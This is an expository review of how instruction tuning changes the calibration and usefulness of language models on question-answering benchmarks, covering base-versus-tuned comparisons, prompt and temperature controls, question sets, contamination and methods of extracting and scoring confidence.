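# How instruction tuning changes the calibration and usefulness of language models on question-answering benchmarks

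## What instruction tuning, calibration and utility mean

Instruction tuning is the training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Almost every chatbot in public use has been through it. Anyone who wants to rely on such an assistant for facts will want to know whether the training made it more useful, and whether users can still trust its confidence or it now sounds sure even when it is wrong.

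Developers publish far more about their models' usefulness than about their calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that every report gave scores on dozens of tests but none gave a measure of calibration. (OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did discuss how tuning had affected that model's calibration.) Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who usually put the same questions to the untuned and tuned versions of an openly downloadable model and compare the answers and confidences.

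### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model is a probability distribution over continuations of a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a continuation made of the tokens y₁ to y_T,

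p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

If a model gives "George" a probability of 0.9 after a question, and "Washington" a probability of 0.8 after "George", the full name has a probability of 0.72. To produce an answer, the software that runs the model either takes the most probable token at each step or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

The first stage of training is next-token training, or pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next tokens more probable. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains that this estimates a distribution, so a perfect result would reproduce the frequencies with which continuations occur in the source text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

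Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on example requests paired with good answers. The model learns the question-and-answer format from these examples. It is still trained to match a distribution, but now the distribution is of answers that somebody selected for being helpful.

Preference optimisation works on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. A newer kind of reinforcement learning replaces human preference with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

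The change of target matters for confidence because each reward is given for a single answer. A model would maximize its reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring answer, even if that answer is doubtful. Wagner and Abend note that developers limit this tendency in practice by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting distribution.

Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, covers everything done after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant, and the result is called a tuned model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term only for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and calls the whole sequence post-training. Lambert illustrates the effect of the sequence with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor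 of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on it, replied that Bush was president and gave the dates of both terms. Both models gave the right name, but only the tuned one stopped after answering. Changes to tuning can also bring large gains on benchmarks. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while changing little else.

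### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that is treated as the model's probability that its answer is right. Researchers get it from the token probabilities, from the agreement among several answers to the same question, or by asking the model to state a number. These methods can give quite different values for the same answer.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Think of a friend at a pub quiz who attaches a percentage to every answer. If the friend is well calibrated, then of the answers given at 70%, 70% are right, and of the answers given at 90%, 90% are right. More exactly, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses,

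P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer given with 70% confidence doesn't show whether the friend is well calibrated, since a well-calibrated person would get about three in ten such answers wrong.

Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy. A model with a mean confidence of 90% that answers 70% of questions correctly is overconfident by 20 points. If mean confidence is below accuracy, the model is underconfident. This measure is easy to read, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%, and is right 70% of the time in each half, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Its overconfidence is therefore zero, even though its confidence is off by 20 points in each half. Most studies therefore report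 expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, regardless of sign.

Whether a model is calibrated depends on the set of questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) formally defines calibration with respect to a particular distribution of questions and correct answers. A model that always reports 70% confidence is calibrated on a set where it gets 70% right, but the same model is 30 points overconfident on a harder set where it gets 40% right.

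The same thing happens with real models. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They had each version choose an answer, then asked it for the probability that the choice was correct. Their question sets included ARC-Easy (grade-school science) and MMLU (a wide range of academic and professional subjects). The last column below is confidence minus accuracy.

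| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, base | 82.2% | 49.2% | −33.0 |
| ARC-Easy, tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | +8.2 |
| MMLU, base | 64.1% | 48.2% | −15.9 |
| MMLU, tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | +23.4 |

Tuning raised the stated confidence by a little over 40 points on both sets. On the easy questions, this brought confidence closer to accuracy because the base model's confidence had been far too low, and ECE fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On the harder questions, confidence rose past accuracy, and ECE increased from 16.6 to 23.7. Whether higher confidence helps or harms calibration therefore depends on where the model started and how hard the questions are. It also depends on how confidence is measured. When Proskurina and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer options instead of the stated numbers, tuning made calibration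 worse on both sets, though only slightly on ARC-Easy.

### Utility, and why it is a separate matter

Utility is a score for how useful an answer is to its user. In the simplest scheme, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the mean utility over a set of questions is the accuracy. Other schemes give partial credit. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines utility as the similarity between the model's answer and a correct one, which suits answers of a sentence or more.

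A model can have good calibration and low utility, or the reverse. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that guesses at random on yes/no questions and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time. But its answers are no more useful than coin flips. Most people would prefer a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports certainty, even though it is overconfident by 10 percentage points and its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

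Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if one has confidences that track its correctness, because those confidences help identify its errors. This requires confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which calibration alone does not guarantee. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

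Base models can resemble the honest guesser. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), a study of how models handle causal language, found good calibration in several base models whose accuracy was poor. It also compared one of them, Pythia 7B, with Dolly v2 7B, which started from Pythia weights and was trained further on instructions. ECE was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly. Pythia's low ECE did not mean it was good at the task, and a reader who saw only the calibration results might well pick the wrong model.

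Making a model more useful can make its probabilities less calibrated when software draws answers at random from those probabilities. Wagner and Abend give the example of a user who asks a model to predict the next toss of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.6, the randomly drawn prediction is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it gives heads a probability of 1, the prediction is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct predictions therefore favours a probability of 1, even though the calibrated probability is 0.6. Software that always takes the most probable answer would avoid this conflict, because it would be right 60% of the time without changing the model's probability of 0.6. Wagner and Abend instead prefer to have the model report the probability as part of its answer.

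### Kinds of questions, and the disagreement

A multiple-choice question lists a few options, so a single token, such as the letter B, can stand for the whole answer. When a question is free-form, the model can word the same answer in several ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one of these strings understates the model's confidence in Paris.

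An ordinary question set is collected without regard to whether models fail on it. A common example is TriviaQA, which contains questions and answers gathered by trivia enthusiasts. An adversarial question set contains questions written or kept because models, or one particular model, answer them wrongly. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions that test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A question set can be adversarial for some models but not others. SimpleQA chose factual questions that were hard for certain GPT models, and another developer's model might not fail on the same ones.

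Researchers disagree about how much calibration a model loses in tuning. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, whereas versions tuned with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled their probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but ECE by 13.1. Wang and Holmes compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after tuning on free-form questions, measuring confidence at the level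 of meaning rather than of tokens. They found that tuning worsened calibration only slightly on most question sets, with TruthfulQA as the exception, and suggested that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Measuring at the level of meaning cannot be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran and colleagues also grouped answers by meaning and still found many tuned models overconfident, while nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The two teams used different models, question sets, prompts and scoring methods, any of which could account for some of the difference in their results.

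## Choosing the models, prompts and question sets to compare

To test tuning fairly, researchers compare a base model with the version tuned from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the two differ only in the tuning. If a tuned model from one developer were more overconfident than a base model from another, differences in size or training text could also explain the gap.

### Finding a true pair

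This requirement rules out the best-known chatbots, because their developers sell access to the tuned models but don't offer the base models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that no analysis of such models can separate the effect of tuning from the differences between models.

Downloadable models don't always come with a base version either. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), companies commonly release the final tuned model and keep the earlier versions confidential. Availability can vary even within a family. Alibaba released base versions of the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the 32-billion-parameter model has no released base.

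A tuned model may not have been trained from the base model that shares its name. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compared base, SFT and further-tuned versions from seven families. In one family, SmolLM2, the parent listed for the SFT release is not the published base model, so the differences between the two may partly reflect training unrelated to tuning. Versions can also be mismatched. Zephyr was tuned from version 0.1 of Mistral 7B, so version 0.3 would be the wrong base model to compare it with. The tuned model's documentation usually lists the parent.

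Even comparing a base model with the version tuned from it may not capture the whole effect of learning from instructions. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the last part of Olmo 3's base training. The result still counts as a base model, but comparing it with its tuned version will miss any effect this material already had.

### Checkpoints between the two ends

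A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. Comparing only the base and final versions shows the total change, but checkpoints from after each stage also show where it happened. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to four successive versions of one model and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The count rose from 63 for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 258 for its Tülu 3 descendant after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning. Two of the paper's tables conflict on whether tuning raises accuracy, so these counts are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its exact size. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found that calibration in a Mistral 7B lineage became much worse with DPO but not with SFT.

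These families offered checkpoints from several stages in late 2026:

| Family | Size | Published versions, in order of training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, charter alignment |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | base, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | base, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
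| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | 8B, 70B | base, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | 7B | base, SFT, DPO |

Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss institutions, is the newest model family. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a final stage that trains the 8B model towards a published charter of principles. Reinforcement learning comes before DPO in Apertus but after it in the Olmo and Tülu families, so "the DPO version" means different things in different families. It is safer to name the whole sequence of training stages.

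Olmo 3 gives the most detailed view of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from its 7B line, all from one base model. Six of them had reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, so researchers can study the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Both Meta and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher can use it to check whether a result depends on one developer's recipe.

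Base and SFT versions are also available for several other families, including MiMo and InternLM2. *Not X, but When* (2026) used them to study a habit of Mandarin chatbot prose. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released another suite, described in *Introducing Olmicro*, of five small base models with 1,707 checkpoints. These checkpoints come from base training, so the suite mainly suits researchers who want to do the tuning themselves.

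### Three conditions for the prompt

A base model that receives only a question may continue with more questions instead of answering. Researchers usually put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting) to show that a short answer should follow. A tuned model has learned to answer inside a chat template, the fixed markup around the user's and the assistant's turns. If each version gets the prompt that suits it best, the comparison resembles real use, but it mixes the effects of the prompt and the tuning.

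The minimum design that separates them is the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used on MMLU, with three conditions:

1. the base model with a plain prompt
2. the tuned model with the same plain prompt
3. the tuned model with its chat template

For any measure, such as ECE, the total change then splits into two parts:

total change = (tuned, plain − base, plain) + (tuned, template − tuned, plain).

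The first bracket is the effect of the changed weights, and the second is the effect of the template. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results, the changed weights accounted for most of the rise in ECE. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applies the same standard to the task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock treats only comparisons on an identical prompt as clean and labels comparisons across formats as confounded.

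The base and tuned models need exactly the same plain prompt for a difference between them to be attributed to the weights alone. Huang and colleagues also ran three conditions, but they gave their base models an instruction and two solved examples, while their tuned models' plain prompt contained only the question. The difference between those conditions therefore includes the effect of removing the instruction and examples.

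Solved examples can also bias the answers. If the answer to the last example is B, the model may lean towards B on the next question. Laubrock alternated the last answer across four sets of examples, asked every question with the answer options in both orders, and averaged the results.

A plain prompt may not suit a tuned model, and even a base model may not answer in the expected form. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 10% and B a probability of 5%, and spreads the rest over words such as "The". Rescaling the two options to add up to 100% gives A a confidence of 67%, even though A and B together received only 15% of the model's probability. Laubrock excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the permitted answers received less than 30% of the probability. Two Gemma 3 base models fell below that threshold on a true-or-false task, with 18% and 25%.

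Templates also differ between model families. In Huang and colleagues' prompts, the Qwen template included a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model it was a helpful assistant, while the Mistral template had no system message. A study should therefore publish the full text each model received.

### Answer style and temperature

Nakkiran and colleagues asked for answers in three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They gave every model, base or tuned, five examples in the chosen style. Without these examples, tuned models tend to write longer answers than base models, and length alone can change the measured confidence.

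Differences in answer length can distort comparisons of confidence, as Huang and colleagues' results for the Zephyr family show. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T). Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 in the SFT version, but the average length of wrong answers rose from 3.2 tokens to 12.5. The fall in confident errors may not mean the model improved, because a full sentence leaves more choices of wording, which lower the mean even if the model is certain of the fact. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues also looked at the first token alone, where the SFT model's probabilities were more concentrated than the base model's. But a model that starts every answer with "The" will be sure of its first token whatever it believes about the fact. Their Tülu 3 results are easier to interpret, since average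 answer length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage.

Reasoning before answering can improve a model's answer, and it makes the probability of the final words depend on the reasoning the model has written. If only the tuned model reasons, the comparison confounds tuning with reasoning. Many recent tuned models reason by default or have a switch for it, such as the one in Apertus 1.5's chat template. To turn reasoning off, Laubrock inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, so the next word had to be the answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used the same method to separate the effect of writing out the reasoning from that of the weights.

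Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature τ, a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

Temperature 1 is the natural choice for studying calibration because it samples from the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. Repeated answers will then agree more often, so the model will look more confident even though its weights are the same. Running the base model at 1 and the tuned model at 0.5 would therefore produce a difference that looks like an effect of tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, and Wang and Holmes drew 10.

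### The question sets

Most of the literature draws on eight question sets. One is NQ-Open, the open form of Natural Questions, in which the model answers without seeing a source document.

| Question set | Origin | Format | Size | Adversarial? | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam and practice questions in 57 subjects | Four options | About 14,000 test questions | No | Some marked answers are wrong |
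| SciQ | Science questions by crowd workers | Four options, or free-form without them | About 13,700 | No | Very short answers, with little variety in wording |
| TriviaQA | Questions by trivia enthusiasts | Free-form, short | About 95,000 | No | Outdated answers |
| NQ-Open | Google searches, with answers from Wikipedia | Free-form, short | 3,610 in the usual test set | No | Outdated answers; ambiguous questions |
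| CoQA | Conversations about a passage | Free-form, with the passage supplied | About 127,000 | No | Tests reading more than recall; questions depend on earlier ones |
| PopQA | Wikidata facts put into question templates | Free-form, short | About 14,000 | No | Ambiguous names; missing alternative answers |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions chosen to be hard for certain GPT models | Free-form, short | 4,326 | Yes, for those models | Difficulty may not carry over to other developers' models |
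| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common human falsehoods | Free-form or multiple-choice | 817 | Yes | Small; online since 2021 |

Few studies use the larger sets in full. Wang and Holmes drew samples of up to 1,000 questions from each of five sets. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error on 1,000 questions is about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two models could be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually reduces the margin of error on the difference.

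The sample should also be random. Huang and colleagues piloted their training experiments on 2,000 questions weighted towards well-known subjects. The starting model made confident errors on 13.2% of these questions, but on 7.25% of the full set of 22,267. They attribute part of the gap to the shorter expected answers in the pilot.

### Outdated reference answers

TriviaQA and NQ-Open date from the 2010s, and some of their reference answers are now out of date. For example, a question about who holds an office may have a reference answer that was right in 2017 but is wrong now. A model that gives the current answer with high confidence is marked wrong and looks overconfident.

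Outdated answers in a question set affect both versions of a model, but the effects don't always cancel out. Suppose the base model's confidence is 5 points below its true accuracy and the tuned model's is 5 points above. If outdated answers lower the measured accuracy of both by 3 points, the base model's gap shrinks to 2 points and the tuned model's grows to 8. Tuning then appears to have made calibration much worse, even though the two models were equally far from calibrated.

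Wang and Holmes used GPT-4o to help remove such questions. For each question, they gave it the reference answer and the year of that answer, and asked whether the answer had probably changed by 2023. The prompt listed typical cases: recent events and records, the latest season of a running television series, and current holders of offices or titles. It also included a solved example about the year Botswana's currency first circulated, which can't change. GPT-4o had to give a one-sentence reason, then a yes or no. Since its knowledge could also be wrong or out of date, they instructed it to rely on common sense and the reference answer in doubtful cases.

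The filter changed none of the main findings, which suggests that outdated answers did not cause the observed pattern, though they might for other models or later years. The filter takes little effort to apply, so it is worth repeating with an end date later than 2023.

### Leaked questions

Contamination, or leakage, means that a model's training data includes test questions and their answers. Training on a question together with its answer raises the probability the model assigns to that answer. The model becomes more accurate and more confident on the leaked question without getting better at new ones.

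Leakage of test questions into the tuning data can hide overconfidence. For example, a tuned model might get 60% of new questions right with a mean confidence of 80%, which makes it overconfident by 20 points. If 200 of 1,000 test questions were in its tuning data, and it answers all of those correctly with a confidence near 100%, its measured accuracy rises to 68% and its mean confidence to about 84%. It then appears overconfident by only about 16 points. If the leaked questions were not in the base model's data, only the tuned model benefits, and memorization makes tuning look more helpful than it is.

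Ettinger and colleagues warn that when a base model's training data contain the test, later reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as real rewards do. They add that many of the open-weight models used in such experiments come without their training data, so outsiders can't check for the problem. Ai2 published the data for every stage of Olmo 3, and the Apertus project published its tuning data as well.

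Some checks for test questions in training data cover less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues searched 3,000 preference pairs from their own training for 22,267 test questions and found one match. This result does not show whether test questions were in the data that Mistral, Alibaba or Meta used to tune the models in the main comparison. Searches for matching runs of words can also miss paraphrases and translations.

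Training on a type of question can affect test results even if the training data contains no test questions. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, both with and without roughly 2,000 extra examples of judging who wrote a news text. The extra examples improved the model's judgements of other newspaper and textbook passages, but made it rank chat messages the wrong way round. A tuning set full of multiple-choice questions might likewise change a model's MMLU results without containing any MMLU questions. Laubrock therefore searched the tuning data for tasks of the same type, covering all 939,344 conversations for OLMo 2 and about a tenth of those for Apertus 1.5.

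### What to fix before running any model

- The exact base and tuned versions, after checking which parent the tuned model's documentation names.
- The full text of the prompt in all three conditions, including solved examples and any system message.
- The style of answer, and whether the models reason first.
- The temperature and the number of answers per question, with the same values for every version.
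- A random sample from several ordinary sets and at least one adversarial set, with the same questions for every version.
- The end date for the outdated-answer filter.
- The method for finding leaked questions, and a plan to report results with and without them.

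## Extracting confidence and marking answers

For every question, a calibration test needs a confidence between 0 and 1 and a mark that records whether the answer was right. Researchers have to construct both, and their choices can change how overconfident the same model appears.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of confidence measure matters. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, naming Canberra seven times, in three different wordings, and Sydney three times. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each word is one token and that the answer frequencies match the model's probabilities exactly.

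| Answer | Samples out of 10 | Probability of the string | Geometric mean of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| "Sydney" | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

### The probability of an option letter

The simplest measure turns the question into a multiple-choice one, with the options (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth. The prompt ends where the answer should begin, and the researcher reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. Dividing by the total for all the letters gives the confidence in option k:

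confidence = p(k | x) / Σⱼ p(j | x).

If the four letters have probabilities of 0.18, 0.72, 0.04 and 0.02, which add up to 0.96, the model's confidence in Canberra is 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75. This takes one run of the model and access to its token probabilities.

The prompt has to show the answer options. Otherwise, Kadavath and colleagues point out, an answer's probability depends on its wording, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" share the probability of the same answer. But when the options are shown, the confidence only compares them with one another. If the question left out Sydney and the other three letters kept their probabilities, the confidence in Canberra would rise to 0.92, although the model would have no more information about Australia. Kadavath and colleagues tested this weakness by replacing the last option with "none of the above", so that a model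 could no longer succeed just by ranking concrete options. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely.

### The probability of a written answer

The obvious measure of confidence in a free-form answer is the probability of the whole string, the product of its token probabilities. In the example, the string "Canberra" has a probability of 0.40, but the model names Canberra 70% of the time. If the model were right on 70% of similar questions, this measure would make it look 30 points underconfident.

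Tuning can also appear to raise confidence, as measured by string probability, when it has only made the wording more uniform. If a tuned model still named Canberra 70% of the time but always did so in that single word, the string's probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.70.

Long answers have low string probabilities simply because they have more token probabilities to multiply. The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. Huang and colleagues used it to count confident errors, and Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared it with six other popular measures in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*. It requires token probabilities but only one answer. In the six-word sentence about Canberra, "The" has a probability of 0.10 and the other five words are almost certain once the sentence has begun. The geometric mean is 0.10^(1/6), or 0.68, compared with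 0.40 for the single-word answer. The predictable words offset the one uncertain choice of wording, so a longer answer can raise the mean as well as lower it.

The geometric means of the four answers add up to 1.83, so they can't be the probabilities of four competing answers. They may still be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which would make them useful for ranking. But there is no particular reason to expect answers with a mean of 0.68 to be right 68% of the time.

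### Agreement in meaning

Grouping answers by meaning repairs the problem of wording. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(y | x), over every string y that means c.

For Canberra this is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70. Nobody can list every possible wording, so researchers sample answers and use the share in the largest group. This method doesn't need token probabilities, but it needs many answers and a way to group them.

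Nakkiran and colleagues use the following procedure when a model answers in full sentences:

1. Draw 50 answers at temperature 1.
2. Have another language model, Qwen3-14B, extract a short answer from each reply, so that "The capital of Australia is Canberra" becomes "Canberra".
3. Convert the short answers to lower case and strip the spaces.
4. Ask Qwen3-14B whether the remaining answers are equivalent, and merge those that are, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA".
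5. Use the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the confidence, and mark that group's answer against the reference.

If the model replies with only a word or phrase, simple text processing replaces the extraction in step 2. Mathematics problems don't need step 4, because the software can compare the final numbers or symbols directly.

Confidence estimates are more precise with more samples. If the true share for Canberra is 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 points with ten samples and 13 points with 50. Much of this error averages out over many questions, but choosing the largest group also introduces an upward bias. If a model is equally likely to name either of two cities, the larger group will contain an average of 62% of the answers with ten samples and 56% with 50. The bias almost disappears when a model nearly always gives the same answer, so using few samples can inflate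 a base model's confidence more than that of a tuned model with less varied answers. Tian and colleagues used ten samples to save money, after finding that 20 did not meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration.

Measured calibration also depends on which answer the researcher marks. A model might give the right answer in 60% of its samples on every question and scatter the rest over many wrong ones. Its most common answer is then almost always right, but its confidence in that answer is only 60%, so it looks underconfident by about 40 points. If the researcher marked one randomly drawn answer instead, accuracy would be 60% and the model would look perfectly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the underconfidence of base models that reason through grade-school mathematics problems this way.

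Some definitions of agreement are looser. One measure Ilia and Aziz tested counts the samples that do not contradict the answer. A vague answer such as "a city in Australia" contradicts neither Canberra nor Sydney, so it could get a confidence of 100%.

Like temperature, a provider's default top-p setting can exaggerate agreement between sampled answers. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Tian and colleagues kept each provider's default, which was 1.0 for the GPT models and 0.7 for Claude. At 0.7, a token with at least 70% of the probability is always chosen. Sampled confidences from the two companies' models were therefore measured under different conditions.

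### P(True)

P(True) asks the model to check an answer it has already given. The researcher takes one answer, puts it into a new prompt with the question, and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is

P(True) = p(A | x, answer) / [p(A | x, answer) + p(B | x, answer)].

If A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.15 when the proposed answer is Canberra, P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. The answer's wording matters much less here, because the model judges the answer it is shown and replies with a single letter. However, each proposed answer gets its own prompt, so the results need not add up to 1, and the same model could give Canberra 0.80 and Sydney 0.40.

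Kadavath and colleagues found that without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty solved examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, particularly on questions with short answers. In the Australian example, a model shown only Sydney may rate it as plausible, but has to compare the two cities if it is also shown Canberra.

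### Stated confidence

The last method is to ask the model for a number. Tian and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

- **One turn.** The prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. The model might reply with Canberra and 0.95.
- **Two turns.** The model gives only its guess, and a second message asks for the probability. It might now reply with 0.90.
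- **Several guesses.** The model lists two or four guesses with a probability for each, in one turn or two. The researcher keeps the guess with the highest probability. The model might give Canberra 0.80 and Sydney 0.15.

Asking models for several guesses is an idea from psychology, where considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence. Tian and colleagues also let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They converted each phrase to a number in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy on other questions when it chose that phrase. The second method uses marked answers to correct the model's calibration, so its results are not comparable with those for raw confidence.

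Stated confidence requires no token probabilities and only one or two runs. But the number is generated text, and may be only weakly related to the probabilities the model assigns to its answer. With a base model, the solved examples in the prompt must also include confidences, which the model may imitate.

### When a provider withholds token probabilities

Anyone who runs a downloadable model can read all its token probabilities, so researchers can use every method of extracting confidence on downloadable pairs of base and tuned models. Commercial chatbots give less access to these probabilities, which limits the choice of methods.

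| Measure | Confidence in Canberra (illustrative) | Works without token probabilities? | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 0.75 | Only by repeated sampling | 1 |
| String probability of "Canberra" | 0.40 | Only by repeated sampling | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.40 to 0.68 | No | 1 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.70 | Yes | 10 to 50, plus grouping |
| P(True) | 0.80 | Only by repeated sampling | 2 |
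| Stated, one turn | 0.95 | Yes | 1 |
| Stated, two turns | 0.90 | Yes | 2 |
| Stated, two guesses in one turn | 0.80 | Yes | 1 |

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting the replies. If the model answers "true" eight times out of ten, P(True) is about 0.80. Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) this way in 2023 because many commercial models did not return token probabilities.

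Access has narrowed at two of the largest providers. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's late-2026 developer guide, tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family. The same rule applies to temperature and top-p, so researchers can still sample Astra repeatedly but can't adjust either setting.

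Google added token probabilities to its Gemini service for businesses in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see how the model chooses its words. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models, and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return token probabilities.

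For the strongest chatbots, researchers can estimate confidence only by asking the model to state it or by measuring how often its sampled answers agree. They may therefore be unable to check whether findings about token probabilities in small downloadable models hold for the models most people use.

### Exact match and longer answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because software only has to compare two letters. Exact match, the traditional method for free-form answers, accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization and punctuation. If the reference is "Canberra", exact match rejects "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

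Exact match penalises the longer answers that tuned models tend to write. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2024) reports human marking of 1,200 answers from four tuned models that could consult retrieved passages. Exact match accepted only 22% of the 961 answers that people judged correct, and one of the 239 they judged wrong. On Natural Questions, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.6% by exact match but 59% by the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in its reply. A small model trained on the style of the reference answers scored 47% by exact match and 54% by word share, so the choice of marking rule reversed the ranking.

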